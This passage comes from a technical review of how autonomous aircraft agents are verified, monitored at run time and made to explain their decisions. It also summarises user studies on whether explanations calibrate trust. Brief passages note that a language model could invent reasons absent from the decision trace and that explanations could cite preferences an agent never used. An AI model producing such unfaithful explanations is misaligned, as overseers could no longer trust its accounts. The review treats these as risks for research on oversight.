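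A run-time monitor can connect the two stages. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes the environment using trace expressions, a notation that specifies which sequences of events may occur. Software generates both the environment model for AJPF and the run-time monitor from this description. If the real environment violates the assumptions used in model checking, the monitor reports it.

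The researchers tested the method on a Gwendolen agent for a car's cruise control. The agent receives four yes-or-no inputs, which indicate whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, and whether the driver is braking or accelerating. They checked whether, once the car has believed conditions are safe, it will always either be braking or eventually believe they are safe again.

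With all 16 combinations of inputs allowed, AJPF explored 949 states in 18 minutes and 55 seconds using a handwritten model. A model generated from an equivalent trace expression had the same number of states and took about a minute longer. The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, which left ten combinations. With these, AJPF explored only 355 states in 4 minutes and 45 seconds.

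Assumptions about the environment can also make an unsafe program appear to satisfy a property. Ferrando and colleagues changed the agent so that it could not override the driver. The property then failed in the unrestricted model, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions would prevent the car from braking. It still held in the restricted model, which ruled out such a driver. In a motorway simulation, the researchers could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor logged the violation as it happened but did not stop the car.

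In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) added a more readable language for writing the assumptions, which their software translates into trace expressions. They also applied the method to a simulation of the Curiosity rover on Mars.

During testing, developers can use a monitor's reports to correct their assumptions and repeat the model check. For operation, the 2018 paper suggests handing control to a human or a failsafe system, or reasoning about whether the current situation is safe. An unmanned aircraft can hand control to a human only while its radio link is working.

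A monitor is also limited by its inputs. It could detect a fuel reading that rises during a flight, because fuel should not increase in the air. But if the detect-and-avoid sensor misses an intruder, a monitor that receives only that sensor's output cannot detect the miss without a second source, such as the other aircraft's transponder. The 2018 version could express constraints between beliefs but not between an action and a later belief, so it could not specify, for example, that the heading should change after a command to turn.

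### Switching to a trusted function

Run-time assurance, which ASTM International describes in its standard practice F3269, adds a way to act on what a monitor detects. A complex function controls the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks that the aircraft stays within defined safety limits. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch transfers control to a recovery function developed to a higher standard of assurance. The recovery function might level the wings, climb, turn away or land.

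In the head-on encounter, the Executive could respond first. If the aircraft had not started to turn by the time the intruder was about 14,300 feet away, the monitor would have to order the same turn to preserve 500 feet of separation. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet and both aircraft flying at 161 knots, the Executive would have about ten seconds to act. A real design would need a larger margin, since 14,300 feet is only a rough estimate.

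If the monitor, switch and recovery function are reliable, an error in the Executive's intruder plans should not cause a collision in this encounter. For some hazards, this kind of protection is a good argument that the Executive need not be verified. A simple function that measures distance and turns away is easier to check than an agent with dozens of plans, and it protects the aircraft whatever kind of program makes the decisions. A manufacturer that installs such a function could reasonably ask a regulator to accept less evidence about the Executive's collision avoidance.

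The argument works only if the monitor can recognise the danger while a safe response is still available. Fuel is a counterexample. If the Executive accepts a route based on an old fuel reading, the aircraft may appear normal for an hour. By the time a monitor detects that the tank is nearly empty, the recovery function can only choose where to land, and the options may be a road and a field with people in it. That choice needs the kind of reasoning that designers wanted to keep out of the simple recovery function.

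Many of the Executive's other duties have no obvious physical limit to monitor. An aircraft that taxis without clearance may be moving at a normal speed along a normal route. To stop it, a monitor would also have to receive and interpret the air traffic controller's messages, which would duplicate part of the agent. The recovery function can also be wrong for the situation. For example, turning right is dangerous if the intruder is about to turn left, and Webster and colleagues had to add plans to their 2011 agent to handle this case. And if the agent keeps triggering the switch, other pilots and controllers will see an aircraft that repeatedly abandons its route.

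A trusted fallback reduces the need to verify some decisions, but the rest still need verification. Engineers could use model checking mainly for permissions, instructions, and decisions whose consequences appear too late for a monitor to catch, such as accepting a route. If the fallback and the Executive depend on the same sensor, neither will respond to an intruder that the sensor has missed.

### When a neural network supplies the beliefs

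An aircraft that has to detect other traffic with a camera will probably use a neural network to recognise it. Ferrando and colleagues (2021) note that an agent's inputs may include image classifiers developed with machine learning. The network's output becomes a simple statement, such as `intruderAircraft`, which the agent reasons with like any other belief. The proof about the agent does not change, because AJPF already tries the input as both true and false, regardless of how the aircraft produced it.

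The assumption about the sensor is hard to justify. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues give three reasons why neural networks are hard to analyse. They may have millions of parameters, small changes in the environment can alter their output, and they usually lack a formal specification because developers train them on labelled examples. Engineers can specify that a fuel gauge must be accurate to within two litres, but they have no equivalent specification for which arrangements of pixels show an aircraft.

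Păsăreanu and colleagues propose assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems, in which engineers start from the safety requirement for the whole system and generate the assumptions that the network must satisfy for the system to meet it. This can avoid the need to define completely what counts as an aircraft in an image. For VEC123, the result might be that the network must report an oncoming aircraft by the time it is 14,300 feet away and keep reporting it until it has passed. Engineers can test a network against this kind of requirement, but tests will not prove that the network always meets it.

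The second half of that requirement matters because, in the plans described earlier, the Executive turns the aircraft right when the alert comes on and returns it to its route when the alert goes off. If a network detected the intruder in some images and missed it in others, the aircraft could turn away and back several times as the two aircraft got closer. The Executive would still satisfy the collision formula, because it would enter the emergency-avoid phase after every alert. AJPF would explore this sequence of inputs and report no error. Engineers could add a property about how long the aircraft must stay in that phase, or filter the network's output before it reaches the agent. A run-time monitor could also check that alerts do not switch on and off faster than a real aircraft could appear and disappear.

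A neural network's errors may also occur together. The PRISM study gave the sensor a 95% chance of recognising an approaching aircraft. If errors were independent, the network would miss in a second image only one in twenty of the aircraft it had missed in the first. But a network that fails to distinguish a white glider from a cloud will probably fail again in the next image, taken a fraction of a second later in the same light. An average over many test images is a poor guide to how long such a failure could last. A recovery function that relies on the same camera would fail at the same time.

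A manufacturer might retrain the network after an incident so that it recognises gliders better, without changing the Executive's program. The earlier proof about the Executive would remain valid, but the evidence about its sensor would apply to a network no longer on the aircraft. Abeywickrama and colleagues say that a fragmented assurance argument cannot accommodate system updates such as this. The manufacturer would have to test the new network against the same assumption before relying on the old proof again.

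## Recording decisions and generating explanations from them

A model checker can establish how the Executive behaves on every flight its environment model allows, but an operator or investigator usually wants to know about one flight. If VEC123 suddenly leaves its route, they need to know what the Executive believed at the time and which plan it followed. A decision trace records this information in time order. Researchers have developed several programs that answer questions by searching such a trace, and the answers depend on what it contains.

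### What a decision trace must contain

The table shows what a trace would need to record at the start of the head-on encounter. The plan is the published one, but the times and identifying numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Example entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07.3, program step 5,218 | Which measurements from the rest of the aircraft belong to the same moment |
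| Event | `intruderHeadOnAlertOn` added, from the detect-and-avoid sensor | What set off the decision |
| Beliefs | `flightPhase(cruise)`, `intruderHeadOnAlertOn` and all others, each with its source | What the agent took to be true |
| Goals | `missionComplete` | What the agent was trying to achieve |
| Applicable plans | Head-on plan, with X = `cruise` | Which options the agent had |
| Selection rule | Earliest applicable plan in the program | How the agent chose between its options |
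| Plan chosen | Head-on plan, in intention 41 | Which option it took |
| Deeds | Delete the alert; add `flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)`; add `store(cruise)`; send `emergencyAvoidOn` | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Outcome | The flight control system accepted the command | Whether the action took effect |

The trace has to cover the agent's history because the plan's first deed deletes the alert. A printout of the agent's beliefs a second later would show that the aircraft was in its emergency-avoid phase, but would no longer include the alert that caused it.

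Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The “why did you do that?” button*, set out to answer end users' questions about why a robot acted as it did. Saving the agent's full state at every step would slow it down, so Koeman and colleagues record only the changes, and software replays them to reconstruct the state at any step. For a Gwendolen agent, they log:

- when the agent creates, selects or modifies an intention;
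- when a plan's guard holds, and which values its variables take;
- which plans apply, and which one the agent selects;
- each action the agent carries out.

The variable values would show, for example, whether the Executive had accepted a route based on an old fuel reading. If only changes are recorded, a single lost entry makes every later reconstruction unreliable, so an aircraft's recorder would probably also need to save the complete state periodically.

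This prototype records most of the items in the table. It leaves out guards that failed, but an investigator could work these out from the reconstructed beliefs. It also leaves out what each action achieved and the rule for selecting a plan, so if a programmer replaced Gwendolen's default rule, as the language allows, the trace would not show the change.

Investigators also need the exact plans the agent was using. In *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026), the agent logs each plan's trigger, guard and deeds when it loads the plan. Without this log, an investigator might read an old trace alongside an updated program and infer reasons the agent never had.

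A flight-data record stores measurements such as altitude, heading and control-surface positions. Those measurements would show when and how sharply VEC123 turned, but several different decisions could have produced the same turn. A decision trace identifies the decision but cannot show whether there really was an intruder. Investigators therefore need both records, timed by the same clock. Luckcuck describes an "ethical black box" that would record a system's sensor input and internal state, so that people could check its decisions after a failure.

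A model checker's error report resembles a decision trace because both list successive states of the agent program. However, the report describes a possible run, within an environment model that engineers wrote, that violates a stated property, while a decision trace records what the agent actually did, whether or not it violated anything.

### Tracing an action back to its causes

To answer the question "why did you do that?", the program that Koeman and colleagues wrote works backwards through the trace:

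1. It finds the action and notes which intention it belonged to.
2. It finds the most recent earlier point at which the agent selected a plan in that intention with this action among its deeds.
3. It gives two reasons for the selection: the plan's guard held, and an event had occurred that the plan responds to.
4. If the user asks about a belief in the guard, it finds where that belief came from. The agent either started with it, received it from a sensor or added it while following another plan.
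5. If another plan added the belief, the program explains that plan in the same way. The chain ends at a sensor reading or at the agent's initial beliefs and goals.

In the head-on encounter, the Executive sent `emergencyAvoidOn` because it had selected the head-on plan, which contains that command. It selected the plan because the alert had come on and it believed the aircraft was cruising. Asking about the alert leads to the detect-and-avoid sensor, where the explanation ends. Asking about the flight phase leads to the plan that began the cruise, and further questions could lead back to the start of the mission. The program normally stops after explaining one plan, and the user clicks on a belief to continue.

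The program needs the intention's number to identify which plan caused an action when two unfinished plans both contain it. An earlier explanation system by Winikoff avoided this problem by assuming that the agent finishes each plan before doing anything else.

The answer leaves out the direction of the turn, which the route planner chose, and the aim of avoiding a collision, which is never one of the Executive's goals.

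Programmers put answers into English by supplying a dictionary of phrases for the agent's beliefs and actions. Koeman and colleagues wrote one for an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a path based on wind speed, wind direction and tolerance of risk. Their dictionary turns `enactRoute(route2, t2)` into "enact route2 with target t2". The dictionary is separate from the agent program, so model checking the program would not reveal a misleading phrase.

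### Explaining why something did not happen

People often ask about an action because they expected a different one, which researchers call the foil. An agent may fail to carry out the foil for several reasons, and the trace must record different information to explain each one.

| Why the foil did not happen | Where to find the reason |
|---|---|
| No plan contains it | The agent's plans |
| The event that triggers its plan did not occur | The record of events |
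| The plan's guard failed | The beliefs and goals at that moment |
| The agent preferred another applicable plan | The applicable plans and the selection rule |
| An earlier deed in the same plan failed | The outcomes of the deeds |

Koeman and colleagues left why-not questions to later work. Davies and Esfandiari answer them for programs in AgentSpeak, another BDI language, by comparing two plans:

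1. Their program finds the plan behind the action that the agent actually took.
2. It searches the agent's other plans for any that contain the foil. If there are several, it takes the one whose trigger and guard are most similar to those of the first plan.
3. It lists the conditions that the foil's plan required and the actual plan did not.
4. For each of these conditions, it searches backwards for the last event that left the condition unsatisfied before the agent made its choice.

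One of the three test programs controls a car that turned left at an intersection where it normally turns right. The plan for turning right required the belief that right was the chosen route, and the explanation method found the moment when the agent deleted that belief. Alone, this shows little more than that the car had decided not to turn right. The useful explanation is that an earlier traffic report caused the deletion, but the method can follow the chain back that far only if the trace links the deletion to the plan that made it.

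For VEC123, suppose an operator asks ten seconds into the turn why the aircraft has not returned to its route. The Executive's plan for returning has a guard with two conditions, and both hold: the agent believes that it is in the emergency-avoid phase and has stored the phase to return to. The aircraft has not returned because the plan's trigger, a sensor report that the alert is off, has not yet arrived.

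A why-not question would also have been more useful than a why question for the fuel-belief error. Asking why the agent had not deleted the first fuel reading would have led to the fault, because none of the plans it used before take-off deleted it. Asking why the agent held the leftover belief would have led only to the message that reported the fuel level.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), Winikoff instead uses the foil as a filter, collecting every reason for the action and then keeping only those that distinguish the action from the foil. Davies and Esfandiari compare the two methods using a household robot that ordered beer instead of fetching it from the fridge. The full explanation contains the robot's goal and three beliefs, and filtering reduces it to the belief that there was no beer in the fridge. Davies and Esfandiari's own method gives the same condition and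 the event that removed the belief that beer was available. An operator may need only the condition, but an investigator would also want the event and its time.

Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that their method cannot always explain a choice between two applicable plans. The trace would need to record why the agent selected one over the other. If the Executive took the earlier plan in its list, the recorded reason would be that it came first, which does not explain why the programmer put it there.

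### Explaining a choice by preference

One way to give a better answer is to build preferences into the program. In *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021), Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues add "valuings", which express how much the agent values each option's features. In their example, a visiting academic called Jo cares most about quality and can get poor coffee from a kitchen, good coffee from a colleague's office or very good but expensive coffee from a shop.

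If Jo goes to the shop, the explanation can have three parts:

- the condition that made this option possible, which is that Jo had money;
- the conditions that ruled out other options, such as the colleague being out of her office;
- a preference for the shop over any option that was still available, in this case the kitchen.

Winikoff and colleagues also include in their explanations the agent's goals, steps it took to prepare for later steps, and earlier attempts that failed. If Jo had walked to the office and found it empty, the explanation would mention the failed attempt to get coffee there.

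The method for choosing the least bad option in an emergency already contains preferences of this kind. An agent that landed on a road could explain that it rejected the field with people because that option had a rank 5 violation, while the road's worst violation was rank 4. An agent avoiding the erratic intruder could explain that it returned to base because it had already tried turning left. These explanations would be more informative than citing the order of plans in a list.

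Explanations that cite preferences would be accurate only if the agent used those preferences to choose. Suppose a programmer left the Executive's selection rule unchanged and added a note that one plan was safer than another. A program could turn that note into a convincing explanation, but the agent would still have chosen the plan because it came first. If someone later reordered the plans, the agent's choice would change and the explanation could be wrong.

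### Finding where two accounts differ

A long explanation can be tedious when the user already knows most of it. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) proposes a dialogue in which two participants compare their versions of what happened until they find a difference. Each participant has a set of plans, a ranking of those plans and a record of the agent's beliefs over time.

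The dialogue begins when one participant asks why an action did or did not occur at a particular time. The other might name the plan responsible. The first can accept this, ask why the agent selected that plan, or name another plan they expected it to use. If the participants discuss a belief, each states the period in which they think it held. The dialogue can expose three underlying differences: one participant does not know about a plan, they rank two plans differently, or they have different information from the sensors.

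In one example, a rover stops at a waypoint instead of continuing to its drilling site. The participants agree that the rover had reached the waypoint and had the goal of moving on. One believes the terrain ahead had been safe since time 6, but the rover perceived at time 15 that it was no longer safe. In another example, a robot inspects storage barrels when the questioner expected it to inspect a wall. Both plans were applicable, and the dialogue shows that the questioner wrongly thought inspecting the wall had priority.

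Dennis and Oren prove that a participant can always reply to an open question, and that every dialogue ends. They also prove that if the two versions disagree about an action, at least one possible dialogue reaches an underlying difference. The upper limit on the number of moves grows with the product of the number of plans, the number of beliefs in each guard and the number of time points. For an agent with 36 plans, three beliefs per guard and 1,000 time points, the product is 108,000. The dialogue therefore needs a strategy for choosing questions, so Dennis and Oren have each participant ask only about points on which their own record differs.

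Software played both participants in their tests, including the one labelled as the human. Many dialogues contained apparently unnecessary digressions, and the researchers chose compact examples for the article. Their method also assumes that both participants apply the program's rules correctly, but a person might forget a belief or misunderstand how the agent selects plans.

The agent language in these tests is also simpler than Gwendolen. It has no separate goals, allows only one action per plan and does not support several intentions at once. Dennis and Oren show informally how to represent these features in the simpler language, but warn that turning the result into a dialogue users can follow will not be trivial. For example, a plan that sends two commands would become two plans, linked by an extra belief that means nothing to an operator.

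### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose the aircraft ahead of VEC123 was flying away from it, but the simulation's placeholder sensor still sent the Executive a head-on alert. The trace and the explanation would be the same as in a real head-on encounter. The explanation would say that the Executive began to avoid an intruder because the sensor had reported one, which accurately describes the decision even though the report was false.

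An investigator could discover the error by comparing the trace with a radar recording. In a dialogue using Dennis and Oren's method, the investigator's and agent's accounts would match on the plan, its guard and the flight phase, and differ only on the intruder. The dialogue would end with the agent's report that it had perceived the alert, which would direct the investigator to the sensor rather than the Executive's plans.

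If the sensor misses a real intruder, there is no avoidance action to ask about, so the investigator would have to ask why the Executive did not begin emergency avoidance. The answer is that the alert never came on. Dennis and Oren's rules allow the agent to answer that it never had the belief. The method in *Ex-Plan* has more difficulty because it looks for an event that left the condition unsatisfied. If VEC123 had avoided a different aircraft an hour earlier, the method would find the deletion of that earlier alert and present it as the reason, even though it has nothing to do with the missed intruder.

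The trace should also record when the Executive polls the sensor and receives no alert. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell whether the sensor missed an intruder or the Executive never polled the sensor, as happens during the approach.

### Whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that actually produced the decision. Explanations of a neural network often come from a separate procedure, such as one that estimates which parts of an image most affected the result. The network did not use that account to reach its result, so someone has to show that the two match. For a BDI agent, the explanation can cite the same guard and plan that the program used. This is a real advantage, but it depends on several conditions:

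- the trace is complete and matches the version of the program that was running;
- the dictionary correctly translates the program's terms;
- any preferences in the explanation influenced the choice;
- shortening the explanation does not remove a reason that matters.

Engineers could test whether an explanation is faithful by rerunning the program on the recorded inputs and checking that it makes the same choice. They could then change a belief cited in the explanation and see whether the choice changes. Davies and Esfandiari do not rerun the agent. Their method finds a condition that could have blocked the foil, but does not show that the agent would have chosen the foil if the condition had held, because a different plan might still have taken precedence.

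Conventional software can also give faithful explanations. Koeman and colleagues describe the Whyline, a tool by Ko and Myers that answers why and why-not questions about ordinary Java programs from a recorded run. Its creators say it does not suit runs longer than a few minutes or programs that handle large amounts of data. For explanation, the main advantage of a BDI agent over conventional software is that its trace can be shorter and uses more familiar terms, because it records beliefs and plans instead of every operation in the underlying code.

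Dennis and Oren question how much these terms help people understand the agent. They point out that low-level plans can be too detailed to follow and can depend on obscure features of the programming language. Understanding them may take about as much effort as understanding any other program. This weakens the claim that BDI agents are explainable simply because their reasons are explicit, since engineers still have to select those reasons and present them in a form that other people can use.

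Even a faithful explanation cannot show that the plan was good. If an inspector asks why the Executive avoids an intruder when an alert comes on, the trace leads to a plan that specifies this response. Whether the response is right depends on the Rules of the Air and the judgement of the people who wrote the plan. Engineers could link each plan to the rule or requirement behind it, but that would explain the programmer's decision, not the agent's.

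The explanation also cannot show that a belief was true or how a learned component produced it. If a neural network reports an intruder, the chain of reasons ends at that report, just as it would for a simple switch. If the recorder stored the camera image, an investigator could check it for an aircraft and might find that the network was wrong, but the image would not show why the network made the error.

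### Explaining future actions

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) proposes designing explanation into a system from the start. Its Central Executive consists of a BDI agent, which makes the high-level decisions, and an Explainer, which stores information and answers questions. VEC123's Executive corresponds to the BDI agent alone, not to the whole Central Executive.

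All of the system's information passes through the Central Executive. Other components may communicate directly with each other if they send the Executive the same information at the same time. In VEC123, this would let the Explainer record the route planner's reasons for turning right, if the planner produced any. At present, the Executive receives only a summary of each route.

The paper's example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. When the rover detects an obstacle on the way to one waypoint and goes to another instead, the Explainer gives the obstacle as the reason. It could also show the operator an image of the obstacle, so the operator can judge whether the rover's belief was correct.

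The architecture also supports questions about actions that the agent has not taken. An inspector might ask why the rover cannot go to a waypoint that is too close to a storage drum. The Explainer would have the agent evaluate the instruction in a dry run, without moving the rover, and report what prevented it. An aviation examiner could similarly ask why VEC123 cannot taxi at a certain moment, much as they would question a candidate for a pilot's licence, and expect to hear that it has no clearance.

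A dry run tests only one situation at a time, whereas AJPF explores every situation in its environment model. But the inspector can ask about a specific case that seems worrying without writing a formula. To support dry runs, engineers would have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle and verify that a hypothetical question could not trigger a real command or leave a false belief in the agent. The paper presents the architecture as a vision and leaves the implementation to future work, so it provides no evidence of how well these explanations would work.

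### Adding a language model

A language model could make explanations easier to obtain and read. Its effect on faithfulness would depend on what job it did.

A language model could replace the fixed dictionary and write the agent's reasons in ordinary English, but it might add a plausible reason that is not in the trace. For the head-on encounter, it could easily write that the Executive turned away "to avoid a collision". That was the programmer's purpose, but the Executive has no such goal. Designers could link every reason in the text to an entry in the trace and reject any reason without one. They would also need to check that the text does not leave out an important reason or present one event as the cause of another just because it happened first.

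A language model could also translate users' questions into the terms of the program. The method in *Ex-Plan* needs this translation because the user has to name the foil exactly. But if an operator asked why the aircraft had not "gone around", the model might take this to mean flying around an intruder when the operator meant abandoning a landing. The program could then give a faithful answer to the wrong question. Showing the operator the translated question before answering it would make this mistake easier to notice.

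Letting a language model choose between plans or write new ones during a flight would bring the greatest change. *An Abstract Architecture* suggests that its approach should also work for systems that learn new plans, as long as both the agent and the Explainer can access them. The trace could then record a new plan and the conditions under which the agent used it, but not why the model wrote it. If the model gave its own reasons, someone would have to check them against what it actually did. Engineers would also need to run AJPF again, because its earlier results would not cover the new plan.

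## Whether the explanations help the people who need them

An accurate explanation of the Executive's reasons can still be of little use to the person who receives it. Different people need explanations for different decisions, and some have far less time than others.

| Audience | What they must do | Time available | Sign that an explanation helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Find the fault behind an unexpected action | Hours or days | They find more faults, or find them sooner |
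| Certifier | Judge whether a design is acceptable | Weeks or months | They accept sound designs and reject faulty ones |
| Remote pilot | Decide whether to take over | Seconds | They take over when the agent is wrong and leave it alone when it is right |
| Investigator | Reconstruct an accident | Months | They identify the real cause |

EASA similarly distinguishes between operational and development explainability. The remote pilot has the hardest task. In the head-on encounter, any time spent reading uses up some of the roughly 37 seconds before the two aircraft would meet.

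Every sign in the last column concerns a decision. Researchers more often measure preference or understanding, by asking people which explanation they like or how well they think they followed events. Some also measure trust. Trust is calibrated if it is high when a system deserves it and low when it does not, so an explanation that makes people trust every system more does not calibrate their trust.

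The explanation methods come largely from tools for engineers. Koeman and colleagues adapted theirs from a debugger, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* warns that explanations built on debugging features may mainly suit software developers. Yan, Burattini and colleagues, in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, also count debugging and validation among the uses of explanations. A printout of the agent's beliefs helped engineers trace the fuel-belief error, but this is a single case, and nobody compared these engineers with others who lacked the printout.

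### What people prefer

Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010), in *Do You Get It?*, tested explanations of a BDI agent that cooks pancakes. Three groups of ten people rated explanations of the same 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness. One group received the goal that each action served, another the belief that made the action possible, and the third the agent's next goal or action. Explanations that gave the goal scored slightly better on average, but the best type depended on the action. When participants composed their own explanations from the agent's goals and beliefs, they generally wanted at least one element besides the goal.

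Broekens and colleagues therefore advise developers to make the goal directly above each action meaningful. The Executive would do badly by this standard, because almost any question about why it acted would have the same answer, "to complete the mission".

*Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010) reports a related experiment in which 20 trainees chose which of four types of explanation they found most useful for understanding the behaviour of virtual characters in training exercises. To learn from an exercise, trainees need to understand why a character acted as it did, but their choices do not show how much they learned.

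Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, recruited participants through university lectures, emails to students and social media. Each participant rated and ranked five explanations of why a phone assistant unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket. The explanations combined the assistant's beliefs, desires and preferences (valuings), and links between one action and the next.

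Participants' favourite explanation combined beliefs with valuings. Including valuings multiplied the odds that participants would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Including links reduced the odds by about 69%, but only the longest explanation contained links, so participants may have disliked its length. The favourite was longer than the explanations that gave only beliefs or only valuings, so participants did not simply prefer the shortest one.

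The two explanations without valuings ranked last. One of them gave beliefs and desires, which is roughly what the Executive's trace could supply. An agent that ranks its options in an emergency could supply valuings too. But the result also gives developers an incentive to cite preferences the agent never used, and a survey of which explanations people like would not reveal this.

### Following several drones

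In *Human-agent Explainability* (2020), Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed 27 students a simulation of drones delivering packages. Eleven students saw no explanations, eight saw detailed ones, and eight saw only those that the drones had marked as important. Students who received explanations rated their understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who did not. The comparison between detailed and filtered explanations was less clear. The two groups differed in their ratings of whether one viewing was enough to understand the simulation, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

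Many of the messages were about events, such as a package being damaged, rather than reasons, so "understanding" the simulation partly meant following what was happening.

*The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up online experiment with 90 volunteers, in which BDI agents controlled up to ten drones. All the volunteers received explanations. For one group of 30, a fixed filter removed the less important messages. For the second group, the filter adapted to how busy the situation was. The third group had the adaptive filter and, when something abnormal happened, also received contrastive explanations, which give the reason a drone did one thing instead of another.

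| Measure | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter and contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of understanding (out of 5) | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 |
| Agreement that ten drones were not overwhelming (out of 5) | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| Average error in estimating the 30 deliveries | 15.0 | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Average error in estimating the 12 unexpected events | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

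The third group rated its understanding significantly higher than the first group did, but its ratings did not differ significantly from the second group's. The experiment therefore does not show that contrastive explanations added anything to the adaptive filter. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

The last two rows are more useful because they compare people's answers with the facts. The third group did best, but its estimates of the unexpected events were still wrong by more than five out of 12 on average, even though its members rated their understanding at over 4 out of 5. Mualla and colleagues conclude that participants tended to overestimate how much they understood. A remote pilot with the same misplaced confidence could miss a problem and see no reason to look for it. However, counting events tests attention and memory more than knowledge of why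 the drones acted. The volunteers could also only watch, so the experiment did not test whether they would have intervened at the right moments.

### Trust without better judgement

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports one of the few experiments that compared both full and contrastive explanations with no explanation. Winikoff recruited adults online and analysed 104 responses after removing careless or inconsistent ones. Participants read about three situations involving a pancake robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone.

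Everyone also compared the two types of explanation for each situation. They preferred contrastive explanations in two situations, full ones in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither type differed significantly from giving no explanation. On a five-point scale, the median trust ratings for the two systems were 3.5 and 3.7 with contrastive explanations, 3.3 and 3.5 with no explanation, and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full explanations.

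Participants also said whether they thought the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, those who received full explanations were significantly less confident that it had than those who received none. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, which implies that the full explanations made people's judgement worse in these cases. He suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

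For the same reason, the extra trust from contrastive explanations was probably deserved. But the experiment could not show whether these explanations would help people recognise when a system was wrong. If the explanations raised trust in a faulty drone by the same amount, they would be dangerous.

*Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* gives more direct evidence that trust and performance can diverge. In this online experiment (2022), 180 people worked with an agent on an interactive task. Explanations at the first level of situational awareness, which concerns noticing what is present, led to better performance. Those at the second level, which concerns understanding what it means, increased trust. A manufacturer that chose a display based on users' reported trust in the agent might therefore reject the one that helped them perform best.

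Explanations may also make poor behaviour more acceptable. *An Abstract Architecture* cites research in which explanations compensated for an agent's mildly undesirable behaviour, and presents this as a benefit. That could be true for a household robot, but a certifier should not approve a poor plan just because the agent gives a clear reason for following it.

Explanations do not always lead to over-trust. Winikoff cites work by Kaptein and colleagues in which they made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. To find out whether an explanation calibrates trust, researchers need to include cases where the system is wrong. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) includes such a case in a study of situational awareness among novice and expert drone operators. In one of its 90-second videos, a drone mistakes an object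 on the ground for a person and starts to track it, while the display explains the drone's false belief. A faithful explanation would help here only if the operator compared it with what was on the ground.

### Controllers, pilots and other supervisors

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents direct simulated traffic. Neither is a BDI agent. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon optimises plans for several aircraft together. The display highlighted the other traffic that affected the agent's decision about a selected aircraft. It also showed Falcon's plans and listed both agents' recent instructions.

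The display helped the controllers find weaknesses. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots and posed no real problem. They also saw that Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation, although they could not tell why. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but harder to interpret.

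This is the best evidence here of professionals adjusting their trust to the quality of an agent's decisions. The controllers became more negative when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency does not guarantee trust but helps people decide whether to trust. But they call the findings preliminary and do not give the number of controllers. The study also has no comparison with controllers who watched without the extra information, and an experienced controller might have noticed some of the same faults from the aircraft's movements.

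In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of the everyday work of UK controllers and instructors, Procter and Rouncefield argue that sharing knowledge informally matters as much as formal training. If remote pilots develop trust in the same way, a questionnaire after one session will be a poor guide to how they treat an agent after working with it for a year.

Research with pilots has concentrated on their opinions. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) cites one study by Zhang and colleagues of pilots' attitudes to AI in the cockpit and another of pilots' views on complex decision support. A study from shipping is closer to the remote pilot's job. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervised a collision-avoidance system that explained why it had proposed one manoeuvre instead of another. They liked the explanations and said comparing manoeuvres helped them understand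 the system, but they reported a higher workload. One participant thought such explanations could shorten reaction times in complicated situations, which researchers could test by measuring those times.

Explanations do not always add to the workload. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people using an optimisation program reported less mental demand and effort when they had explanations. Among those given explanations in the form of rules, the average rating of mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100. But the task was unrelated to collision avoidance, and a pilot has less chance to make up the time spent reading.

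### Shorter, contrastive and on-demand explanations

Researchers have proposed three main ways to keep explanations manageable. The first is to shorten them. *An Abstract Architecture* recommends less detail in an emergency, so that the operator does not lose time that could be used to prevent an accident. However, Mualla and colleagues suggest that oversimplified explanations may reduce trust. A short answer could also omit the fact that a remote pilot most needs, such as the age of a sensor reading.

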